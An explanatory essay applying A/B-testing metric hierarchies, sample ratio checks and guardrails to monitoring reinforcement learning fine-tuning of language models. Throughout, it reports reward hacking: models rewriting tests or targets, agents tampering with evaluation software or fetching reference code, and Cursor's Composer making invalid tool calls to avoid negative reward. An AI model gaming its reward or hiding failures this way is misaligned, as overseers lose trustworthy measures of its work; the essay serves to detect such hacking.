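# Guardrail metrics from A/B testing applied to monitoring reinforcement learning fine-tuning

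## A/B tests, RL fine-tuning and the problem they share

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a changed one and compares how the two groups behave. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from text. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods depend on a number that stands in for something harder to measure, and that number can rise while the thing it stands for gets worse. A web company watches revenue or clicks because it cannot directly measure whether it serves people well. An AI developer watches the score, or reward, because nobody can read every answer the model produces.

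Companies that run thousands of A/B tests have met this problem often enough to build routine checks against it. These include guardrail metrics, which a change need not improve but must not worsen beyond a set limit. The problem is more severe for developers of language models because the training algorithm directly optimizes the number they monitor. The two fields have developed largely separately, so the case for applying checks from A/B testing to RL fine-tuning rests mostly on inference from separate bodies of evidence.

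### How an A/B test works

In the simplest design the existing product is the control (A) and the changed product is the treatment (B). Software assigns each user at random to one of them, keeps the user there on later visits, and logs what the user does. The company then computes its metrics for each group. The metric, or weighted set of metrics, that defines success is the overall evaluation criterion (OEC). Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, define the effect of the change as a difference of means:

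effect of B = mean of the metric in B − mean of the metric in A

*Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) formally defines what this subtraction estimates. Every user has two potential outcomes, one under the treatment and one under the control, and the average treatment effect is the average difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same user, so the difference between the group means serves as an estimate. The usual analysis also assumes that one user's behaviour does not depend on which version other users received, an assumption that can fail in a social network.

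Two random groups will differ a little even when the change does nothing. The standard error measures how large such chance differences tend to be. For a single mean it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of users, as Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, define it. Suppose 100,000 users see each version, and 5.0% of the control group and 5.2% of the treatment group buy something. The standard error of the difference is

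√(0.050 × 0.950 / 100,000 + 0.052 × 0.948 / 100,000) ≈ 0.00098,

or about 0.098 percentage points. The observed difference of 0.2 points is 2.03 standard errors, just past the 1.96 that the conventional 95% confidence level requires. With 10,000 users in each group the same difference would be only 0.64 standard errors, and the company could not tell it from noise.

Random assignment lets the company conclude that the change caused the difference. In an example from Kohavi and Longbotham, users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users both experience more crashes and cancel less. If Microsoft had assigned crashes at random, each group would have had about the same share of heavy users and the pattern would have disappeared. Randomisation balances every such factor, including those nobody thought of.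 According to *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), this leaves the change and random noise as the only possible explanations for a difference. The two versions must also run at the same time, or a holiday or news event could affect only one group.

### One step of RL fine-tuning

An RL run repeats a short cycle, often thousands of times. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the core of this cycle, which now commonly takes the following form for reasoning models.

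1. The training software draws a batch of prompts, each of which poses a task.
2. The current model makes several attempts at each prompt. One complete attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts from one prompt form a group.
3. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in its group.
5. The algorithm changes the model's weights, so that rollouts above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely.
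6. At intervals the software saves a copy of the model, a checkpoint.

The comparison within the group comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For rollout *i* with reward *rᵢ*, GRPO computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight rollouts on a coding task pass the tests and earn 1, and the other six fail and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The update then reinforces everything the two passing rollouts did, regardless of how they passed.

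### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model then scores every rollout. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the reward model's weakness to compressing many preferences that vary with context into one number. Easily learned features such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting can win a high score by themselves.

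For some tasks, a program can score the model's output, for example by running unit tests on its code or comparing its mathematical result with the known answer. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The algorithm can stay the same, and only the source of the reward changes. Automatic checks are objective but narrow, because a correct final answer earns the same reward whether the model reasoned its way there or guessed.

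Agent environments add tools and many turns, so the model may read files, run commands and edit code before it finishes. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes tasks where the reward comes only at the end, after potentially dozens of exchanges with the environment. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) notes that a single final reward gives every step the same credit. Useless or harmful steps in a successful rollout are therefore reinforced along with the useful ones. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can also increase its reward by altering the tests, logs or scoring files if it has access to them.

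### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the designers intended. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a small coding environment that makes the distinction exact. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. For example, given 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 64, (3 + 5) × 8 is a solution. One file holds the problem with a blank for the expression, another holds the test, and the model can edit both. It can therefore solve the puzzle, rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the target to a number it already knows how to reach.

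The researchers recorded two scores for every rollout. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 counts as a hack, and the hack rate is the share of rollouts that are hacks. Training used only the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a pattern in data tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. It is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Over Optimization*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. A model that over-optimises its reward does get better at earning it, even on new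 prompts, so the fault is in the reward.

Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, show very poor results to the users in one experiment. These users had to search again, and the advertisements looked better by comparison, so queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives tracked progress by share of queries and by revenue, which made the bug look like a large improvement.

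Simple arithmetic shows why a rising training reward is ambiguous in the same way. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing,

mean training reward = share of rollouts that pass honestly + hack rate.

Suppose the mean reward climbs from 0.40 to 0.70. The model may now solve 70% of its tasks, or it may solve 20% and cheat on another 50%. The curve looks the same in both cases, and collecting more rollouts only measures the combined rate more precisely, without separating solved tasks from cheating.

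Both cases occur in practice. When Khalifa and colleagues applied RL directly to eight publicly available models, all under the same flawed reward, two learned to hack and the other six improved at the puzzle. They also took one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through two versions of the same training. In the first, they trained it before RL on about 15,600 worked examples written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained hacks. After RL, it hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely output and 85.0% when it sampled more freely. In the second, they removed the hacked examples first, and hacking stayed near zero while the true reward levelled off at about 0.78. Every hack earns the full proxy reward, so the model that rewrites its tests must have ended with the higher training reward, and a developer who chose between the two by that reward would have picked it.

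Other kinds of reward produce similar curves. The DeepSeek-AI team, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), plot a run of about 700 steps in which the reward trends upward as performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), training accuracy on two reasoning tasks rises steeply while test accuracy stagnates or fluctuates. Each time, a held-out measure of quality, one that never enters the training reward, exposed the problem. *Countdown-Code* has a perfect held-out measure because arithmetic is very easy to check. Most real tasks have only substitutes that are incomplete or take a lot of effort to obtain.

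### Matching the parts

The table pairs the parts of an A/B test with their nearest counterparts in an RL run. The pairings are inferred from how the two procedures work, and none is exact.

| A/B test | RL fine-tuning | Where the likeness is loose |
|---|---|---|
| User | Prompt | Users arrive by themselves; developers choose the prompts |
| Variant: control or treatment | Checkpoint: earlier or later | A variant stays fixed during the test; each checkpoint grows out of the one before |
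| Headline metric | Training reward | The metric only measures; the reward also drives the change |
| Log filter, such as one that removes traffic from bots | Rollout filter, such as one that removes attempts that ran out of time | A rollout filter also changes what the model learns from |
| Shipping the change | Continuing the run, or releasing the model | One decision becomes two |

The prompt corresponds to the user in an A/B test, and the rollout to a visit. Standard formulas treat units as independent, but rollouts from the same prompt share its difficulty and quirks, much as one person's visits share that person's habits. Sixteen rollouts on each of 100 prompts therefore usually carry less information than one rollout on each of 1,600 prompts.

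The last row, the decision whether to continue a run, matters most for choosing checks. Developers face this decision throughout training and can partly reverse it by going back to an earlier checkpoint, but mistakes still cost money. The DeepSeek-AI team put the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, at 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $202,000 at an assumed rental price. Even a low hack rate matters for this decision because the algorithm amplifies rare successes. If one rollout in a group of eight hacks the test and the other seven fail, the hack's advantage is +2.65. If two rollouts succeeded, each would receive +1.73.

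Deciding whether to release a model means judging how one checkpoint will behave on other people's tasks, and hacks learned in training can carry over to those tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave their trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests had cheated. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that share rose from 0.03 before any of this training to 0.38 after RL. The damage may be hard to see in a general benchmark. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some models that had hacked their reward scored worse on tests close to the training task but almost as well as before on the broader Arena-Hard. The harm may also go beyond lower quality. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of reward hacking, cites work by MacDiarmid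 and colleagues in which models that learned to hack went on to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users.

A promising training run may not yet have produced a checkpoint fit for release, and a run that has gone bad may have produced one early on. At release, a developer can also run an ordinary A/B test that randomly assigns users to the old or new model.

### Where an RL run departs from an A/B test

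An RL fine-tuning run usually has no simultaneous control. Its training curve compares the model with its own past, and other things change during the run, such as the mix of prompts, the software behind the tools or the scoring program after a repair. Developers can, however, load an old checkpoint and a new one and give both the same prompts under the same conditions, which they can't do with past and present versions of a user. This isolates the difference between the two models. Showing that a particular change to the training recipe caused that difference requires a second run without the change, which few developers will want to pay for when the model is large.

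The model also changes at every step, so a measurement can quickly go out of date. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies models that could rewrite their own tests and finds three phases within a run. The model first tries to hack and fails, then goes back to solving problems legitimately for a while, and finally returns to hacking and succeeds. The run would have looked healthy in a spot check during the second phase.

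Finally, the run optimises the model against its score. The Bing bug made search results worse and raised revenue by accident, once. An RL algorithm repeats whatever raised the reward and tries similar behaviour to raise it further, so a flaw in the score that only a few rollouts find by chance early in training can later account for most of the reward. Once a check's result feeds into the reward, the run optimises the model against that check too.

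## Ranking the metrics: goal, guardrail, diagnostic and data quality

The Bing bug raised both queries and revenue per user while it made the search results worse, so Microsoft could not rely on either number to judge a change to the search engine. To find a better one, Kohavi and colleagues took apart a target that Bing's executives already had: its share of all search queries made in a month. Bing's own monthly queries are the product of three terms:

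queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Experimenters set the first term, the number of users, when they decide how many people see each version, so it can't measure success. The third term, queries per session, is ambiguous because people make fewer queries both when they find their answer quickly and when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues would minimise it only if users complete their task, which is hard to observe. That leaves sessions per user, which they made a key component of Bing's OEC because satisfied people come back more often.

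The total number of queries per user can mislead. Suppose the control group averages 10 sessions per user and 2.0 queries per session, or 20 queries per user. A bug that cuts sessions per user to 9.8 and raises queries per session to 2.27 would increase the total by 11%, to 22.2, even though sessions per user, the only term that reflects satisfaction, fell by 2%.

### Microsoft's four types of metric

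Most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment, and only a handful decide whether to ship the change. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, sort them into four types by the job each one does. An analyst goes through the results in this order:

1. Data quality metrics, such as the ratio of users in the two groups, show whether the other numbers deserve trust.
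2. OEC metrics show whether the change succeeded. They must respond within a short experiment and still reflect long-term value.
3. Guardrail metrics, such as page load time, cover harm that the OEC would miss. Almost any new feature slows a page slightly, so teams accept small losses but generally not large ones.
4. Local and diagnostic metrics, such as the click rate on one part of a page, help explain why the OEC moved.

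Data quality metrics come first because faulty data can invalidate all the other metrics. Diagnostic metrics come last because they are easy to change without improving the product. Dmitriev and colleagues note that it is very easy to raise the click rate of one element on a search page at the expense of the others, but very hard to raise the click rate of the whole page.

A metric's type also determines the response when it changes. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* recommends automatic alerts on guardrails, OEC metrics and the ratio of users, with automatic shutdown in the worst cases. One such shutdown ended a Bing test in which a bug sent users to a "page not found" error.

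Spotify uses a similar scheme. In an example from *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes serve as a guardrail in case the extra music only replaces podcasts. Spotify also tests both metrics for deterioration, so a drop in the success metric, music minutes, triggers a warning instead of counting only as a failure to improve.

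### Sensitivity and direction

Shi (2016), in *Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments*, emphasizes that a goal metric must be sensitive enough to register a real effect and must have a clear direction. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) defines direction as agreement in sign, meaning that the metric should go up when a change helps users and down when it harms them.

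Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric*, a checklist from the company's experimentation team, splits sensitivity into two factors:

chance of detecting an effect = chance that a change really moves the metric × chance that the test detects the movement

If one change in five really moves a metric, and the test catches 80% of those movements, the team will detect an effect in 16% of its experiments. The share of changes that move a metric can differ for gains and losses. In a mature product, days of activity and sessions per user are hard to raise in a short time but easy to damage, so the checklist recommends them as guardrails and describes them as poor indicators of success. This advice is hard to reconcile with Bing's use of sessions per user as a goal.

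The tension between a metric's sensitivity and its agreement with the long-term goal seems to be general. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The metrics that moved most often tended to agree least with the long-term value of the company's main goal. The short-term value of that goal agreed best with its long-term value but was the least sensitive metric.

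Developers of RL-trained agents face the same trade-off. *T1* (2026), which describes training an agent to work in a computer terminal, reports the agent's score on the held-out benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 every ten steps. The score rose from 49.4% before RL to 56.2% at step 10, then stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% from step 20 to step 60. The benchmark has 89 tasks, and repeated tests of a single checkpoint vary by about as much as these later scores do. The held-out scores are therefore enough to show that RL helped, but not to rank the later checkpoints. Developers may be tempted to use the training reward instead, because it is available at every step.

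Sometimes it is unclear whether a change in a metric is good or bad because of how the metric is defined. The STEDII checklist gives the example of counting users with one page view, two or three, four to seven, and so on. A fall in the second group is good if those users moved to a higher group and bad if they moved to a lower one. Counting users with at least two views, at least four, and so on removes the ambiguity, because any fall in those counts is bad.

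### A hierarchy for one coding agent

The same four types can organise the monitoring of an RL run. The hierarchy below is an inference from the A/B testing literature, not an established standard. The example is an agent that learns to repair bugs in software projects and earns a reward of 1 when a set of tests passes. A clean solution is one that passes the tests without a hack.

| Level | Metric | Failure it should reveal |
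|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Truncation rate: share of rollouts cut off at the length limit | Unfinished work counts as failure, or the model no longer stops by itself |
| Data quality | Timeout and crash rate | Faults in the tools or servers look like faults in the model |
| Data quality | Share of planned rollouts that reach the update | Some kinds of rollout go missing more than others |
| Goal | Clean solutions on held-out tasks | The reward rises but the agent repairs no more bugs |
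| Goal | Clean solutions in projects absent from training | The skill works only in familiar code |
| Goal | Share of a small sample that expert reviewers would accept | Repairs pass the tests but are unusable |
| Guardrail | Hack rate | The agent learns to cheat |
| Guardrail | Success on unrelated tasks, such as following instructions | Training damages other abilities |
| Guardrail | Tokens per clean solution | Small gains consume a lot of computing |
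| Diagnostic | Training reward, in total and per environment | The algorithm has stopped learning, or one environment supplies all the gain |
| Diagnostic | Response length and number of turns | The agent pads its work or gives up early |
| Diagnostic | Distance from the starting model | The model is drifting unusually fast |
| Diagnostic | Entropy | The model has stopped trying different approaches |

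Suppose the training reward rises from 0.52 to 0.63 between steps 200 and 300. Truncation and timeouts stay at 2%, so the data look sound. Clean success on held-out tasks stays at 41%, but the hack rate, a guardrail, rises from 1% to 11%. A developer who looked at the reward first would probably let the run continue. One who went through the levels in order would stop the run because of the hack rate, then use the reward per environment to find where the hacking began.

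Like sessions per user, the hack rate suits a guardrail because it has little room to improve and plenty of room to get worse. In a healthy run, it starts near zero. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* warns that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback comes from few users, who do not represent the rest, so user ratings may be a poor goal metric once the agent is in use.

Response length is a diagnostic because, as with queries per session, neither a rise nor a fall is reliably good. In *T1*, the average number of turns per rollout roughly doubled, from 10.4 to about 20.7, and then levelled off. *T1* distinguishes this growth from padding because it stopped and came with gains in both the reward and the benchmark. In a variant with a different length penalty, rollouts kept growing past 50 turns. A fall in length is no easier to interpret. Average length can fall because successful attempts became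 more direct, or because successes replaced failures that had run to the limit. In *My FAULT* (2026), which compares ways of training an agent on simulated household tasks, the method with the shortest rollouts late in training solved 120 of 134 test tasks, against 122 for another method. That gap is too small to rank the two methods, but it gives no sign that shorter rollouts were better.

Dividing length by the success rate gives tokens per solved task, a metric for which lower is better. An agent that uses 12,000 tokens per attempt and solves half its tasks uses 24,000 tokens per solved task. If it later uses 18,000 tokens per attempt and solves 60%, it uses 30,000 per solved task, or 25% more. This follows the rule Kohavi and colleagues proposed for search queries, to minimise effort subject to success.

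### Distance from the starting model

The usual measure of how far RL has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide to monitoring, calls it "perhaps the single most important diagnostic" and defines it as

KL = average of log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model),

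where the average runs over text that the trained model writes. Suppose the starting model would choose either of two words with probability 0.5, and the trained model chooses the first with probability 0.9. The divergence at that point is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37.

It is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities.

Training software estimates this from the words the model produced. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used tool, gives the estimate for each token as r − ln r − 1, where r is the starting model's probability divided by the trained model's. In the example, the estimate is 0.14 when the first word comes up and 2.39 when the second does. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, these average to the same 0.37. Unlike the plain logarithm, the estimate is never negative for any token.

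KL divergence has no good or bad direction either. Any learning moves the model away from its starting point, and legitimate learning may move it further than reward hacking does. A hack may need only one unusual command in a rollout of thousands of tokens, which would hardly change the average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which von Csefalvay cites, shows that penalising KL divergence may also fail when a reward model occasionally makes very large errors.

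Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For the two words above, it falls from 0.69 in the starting model to 0.33 in the trained one. In *TRACER* (2026), which trains models to simulate users, entropy falls smoothly as the reward rises and levels off, which the paper interprets as the model becoming more focused. But entropy also falls when a run fails. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies rewards based on signals such as the model's own certainty. In one run, accuracy peaked at 16.6% around step 30 and declined to 13.9% by step 160, while entropy approached zero and responses grew to about 8,100 tokens, near the maximum. With a KL penalty, the model still collapsed, but it produced short responses instead of long ones. An alarm set only for growing length would have missed this second collapse, whereas accuracy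 revealed both.

### Why the training reward is a diagnostic

The training reward works best as a diagnostic metric. It is extremely sensitive because the algorithm directly optimizes it, but a rise is ambiguous because the model can raise it as readily by cheating as by doing the tasks properly. A flat reward or a sudden drop is more useful, since it points to a broken scorer, an unsuitable learning rate or tasks that are too hard.

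*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, shows how a pass rate can rank two systems in the wrong order. To make the reward for its coding agents more reliable, the team filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests and monitored the agents' behaviour for cheating. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the rate of hacked solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56% and the rate of clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these are two parts of one total, the overall pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. By that measure the better agent looks almost eight points worse, the reverse of the Bing bug, which made a worse product look better.

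Misconduct does not consistently raise the reward. The Qwen Team reviewed rollouts from training tasks that an agent solved 60.0% of the time overall. Rollouts in which it retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, but those in which it tampered with the evaluation software passed only 41.5%. Harder tasks may have provoked more tampering, so we can't conclude from these figures that tampering lowered the pass rate. Developers need to count such behaviour directly because an agent could tamper more and more often while the reward stayed flat.

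Von Csefalvay ranks the metrics differently, calling the reward curve the primary indicator of whether learning is happening and placing it in the top row of a monitoring dashboard. That placement is reasonable for an engineer checking that a new run works at all, who should look at the reward first. But deciding whether to continue the run or release the model requires knowing what the agent learned, and rising rewards can reflect hacking, as von Csefalvay also warns.

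The case for demoting the reward is weakest when the reward checks the goal exactly. In *Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic environment described earlier, a program could check the agent's expression against the original numbers, stored where the agent can't edit them. A developer who trained on that score would be optimising the goal itself. Much the same is true of a mathematical proof that software checks against a fixed statement. *AHD Agent* (2026) comes close, since it trains a model to write problem-solving procedures and scores them by running them. Its quality reward rose steadily over 500 steps, and its validation results improved in all four problem domains.

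*The Verification Horizon* goes further and argues that every verifier is only a proxy for human intent. This is persuasive for requests to fix software, where people often notice what they left out only after seeing the result, but less so for a theorem whose formal statement is exactly what somebody wants proved. Even for such theorems, the top metric should be the exact check applied to held-out problems, because the average on training problems also depends on which problems the developer includes and how often the model has seen them.

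### What libraries and technical reports record

RL libraries automatically log mostly quantities their algorithms already compute. Hugging Face's tool records the mean reward from each scoring function, response lengths, the truncation rate and entropy. It also records the share of rollouts from prompts where every attempt earned the same reward, since these provide no training signal for GRPO. It records KL divergence from the starting model only when the developer penalises it. Hugging Face sets this penalty to zero by default, explaining that several studies found it unnecessary, so default runs don't record KL divergence.

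verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to the settings and metrics of another open-source library, describes a similar arrangement. It lists truncation, turns and tool calls, but KL divergence from the starting model and entropy appear only if the developer turns them on. The library does log the divergence between the current model and the one just before it, as does RLinf's *Training Metrics*. That figure measures the size of one step. A thousand small steps can take a model a long way while every reading stays low.

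Held-out testing is also partly optional. In verl, one validation runs before training starts, but periodic validation is off by default. Trinity-RFT's *Monitor Metrics Reference* comes closer to a ranked scorecard, with separate groups of metrics for training rollouts, held-out tasks and data processing. Neither Hugging Face nor verl lists a hack rate. What counts as cheating depends on the environment, so the developer must supply the detector. With Hugging Face's tool, the developer could probably add it as an extra scoring function with a weight of zero, so that the software logs its average without training the model on it.

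Technical reports from 2026 mostly plot the same easily collected metrics. *TRACER* shows reward, entropy and response length. *AHD Agent* adds turns, time per step and validation results for each domain, and *T1* adds its regular benchmark scores. *TRACER* cites its falling response length as evidence that the model did not earn its reward by writing more, but this rules out only one way of gaming a score. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a coding agent found several ways to obtain the reference source code directly. The developers then disabled the version-control commands and hid the project's history, and their analysis of the training run tracks entropy and validation reward. *The Verification Horizon* is unusual in separating hacked from clean solutions.

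Even a simple logged average can be misleading without a data quality metric. In verl, the mean score covers only rollouts that produced a response, and a separate metric records the share that aborted without one. If rollouts on hard tasks began to abort more often, the mean score could rise even though the model had not improved.

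## Checking which rollouts are missing

Some users in an A/B test never reach the final dataset, which causes the same problem as leaving aborted rollouts out of an average. The missing users are seldom a random sample, so companies compare the number of users recorded in each group with the planned split. A difference too large to be due to chance is called a sample ratio mismatch (SRM), and analysts should not trust a test that has one until they know the cause. RL developers can run a more sensitive version of this check because they know how many rollouts they started.

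### The sample ratio test

The test uses the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the observed counts lie from the expected ones:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum is over the groups, and the p-value is the probability of a χ² at least this large if the planned split had worked. lukasvermeer.nl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to these mismatches, gives two examples with 1,000 visitors and a planned 50/50 split. A split of 502 to 498 is unremarkable, with a χ² of 0.016 and a p-value of 0.90. A split of 600 to 400 has a χ² of 40 and a p-value of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

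The ratio alone is not enough to judge a split, because a given imbalance becomes less likely to occur by chance as the number of users grows. A 51/49 split has a p-value of 0.53 with 1,000 users. With 100,000 users, its χ² is 40, which makes it as unlikely as the 600/400 split.

According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, the company's platform runs this test before showing anyone an experiment's results, and it flags p-values below 0.0005. A sound experiment would fall below that threshold by chance only once in 2,000 times, yet about 6% of Microsoft's A/B tests had a mismatch. At LinkedIn, about 10% of tests that analysed only users who met some condition had a mismatch at one time.

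### Causes at each stage

*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, which draws on tests of more than 25 products at four software companies, compares a mismatch to a fever, a symptom with many possible causes. Microsoft groups the causes of a mismatch by the stage at which they arise. The table gives one cause for each stage, with an inferred counterpart in RL.

| Stage | Cause in an A/B test | Possible counterpart in RL |
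|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A bug gives one version too few users | The scheduler sends one checkpoint too few prompts |
| Execution | The new version loads slowly and users leave | The agent works longer and runs out of time |
| Log processing | A filter mistakes active users for bots | A parser throws away malformed tool calls |
| Analysis | The analyst counts only users who saw a new feature | The developer averages only rollouts that gave a final answer |

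Assignment faults can be fairly harmless. *Taxonomy Of Causes* (lukasvermeer.nl) describes software that randomly divided users into 1,000 buckets but gave the control group one too few, making the split 49.9/50 instead of 50/50. The groups remained comparable because assignment was random. A test would typically need about 12 million users for an imbalance this small to cross Microsoft's threshold.

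Faults in execution do more damage, because the change itself affects which users go missing. In one real test from the same website, the control group had 9,463 recorded users and the treatment group only 7,681. The treatment looked slightly better, with 2.51% of users converting (doing what the site wanted) compared with 2.48% in the control. But the treatment page took about five seconds longer to load, and its data contained too few people on mobile devices and Internet Explorer. If the 1,782 missing users gave up waiting, the treatment's 193 conversions came from 9,463 people, and its true rate was 2.04%, about 18% below the control's.

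A filter applied during log processing can make a real gain look like a loss. A team at Microsoft's news site MSN increased the number of slides in the homepage's image carousel from 12 to 16, expecting people to use it more. The results showed a significant drop in engagement, but they also showed a mismatch in group sizes, with fewer users in the treatment group than planned. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that the company's bot filter counted how many distinct actions each user took and removed users with extreme values. The extra slides had made some real people so active that the filter classified them as bots. After the team adjusted the filter, the mismatch disappeared and the test showed a large gain in engagement.

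Mistakes in the analysis can cause a mismatch even when the logs are complete. Suppose a shop adds a coupon code field to its checkout page and analyses only users who saw the field. The control group will be almost empty, because its page doesn't have the field. The shop should instead compare all users who reached the checkout page, since users in both groups can reach it.

### Mismatch within one metric

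The number of users in each group can match even when the number of records behind a metric does not. In another MSN test, the treatment opened homepage links in a new browser tab instead of the same one. Average page load time rose by 8.32%, which was surprising for a one-line change. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the treatment group also had 7.8% fewer homepage loads. People in the control group returned to the homepage with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's stored copy. People in the treatment group still had the homepage open in the old tab, so these fast reloads were missing from their average.

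Multiplying the two changes gives 0.922 × 1.0832 = 0.999, so the total time spent loading homepages hardly changed. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend showing the numerator and denominator of every such ratio separately, then looking for a part that both groups share. Here, that part was the load time of pages that people reached without using the back button.

Skype ran into a subtler version of this problem when it tested a new way of delivering notifications to its iPhone app. Some measures of call quality changed sharply while closely related ones did not, although the new notifications had nothing to do with calls. The app stored its usage records on the phone and sent them in batches over wifi, deleting old records when the storage filled up. The new notifications kept the app awake for a few extra seconds, which gave it more time to send a batch. Fewer records were lost, so metrics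 based on the phone's records changed, while those based on the server's records stayed the same.

Dmitriev and colleagues suggest two ways to measure such losses. If the server also logs an event, the company can compare the server's count with the phone's. Otherwise, the phone can number its records, and gaps in the numbering show how many are missing. RL software can similarly give each rollout an identifier when it starts and check which identifiers reach the update.

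### Broken tool calls at Cursor

In the MSN and Skype tests the records went missing by accident. In RL, the model can learn to make them go missing. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe such a case at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on the sessions of its real users, in a cycle that takes about five hours:

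1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system updates the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

Because the cycle is short, the model in training is identical or nearly identical to the one that produced the data. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

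Cursor at first discarded all examples with invalid tool calls, presumably because they looked like faulty data. Its Composer model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

A simple reward scheme, not Cursor's own, illustrates the incentive. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. Discarding an example has roughly the same effect on training as a reward of 0. On a task that the model solves 30% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a broken call is better. On a task that it solves 80% of the time, an honest attempt earns +0.6 on average and is better than a broken call. Broken calls can spread even if they are never rewarded, because training makes failed attempts less likely and some of the lost probability shifts to behaviour that is never penalised.

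Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples. In the scheme above, a broken call would now earn −1, less than a genuine attempt at even a hard task. Jackson and colleagues also found a related hack in which Composer avoided risky edits by asking questions instead, but this one left no records missing.

The MSN filter removed the best outcomes and made a good change look bad. Cursor's filter removed failures, so any average over the remaining examples would have made Composer look better than it was. Counting the discarded examples at each checkpoint would probably have revealed the trend, but it would not catch an agent that rewrites its tests, because that rollout finishes normally and stays in the data.

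### Where RL pipelines drop rollouts

Most RL systems remove some rollouts on purpose, often with good reason. If a server crashes, the model didn't cause the failure and should not learn from it. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean language model, describes software that logs a reason for every unsuccessful rollout and excludes those that failed because the environment collapsed. If more than half of a group survives, the software duplicates survivors to restore the group's original size; otherwise it discards the whole group. When five of eight rollouts survive, for example, it adds three copies, so some rollouts count more than once.

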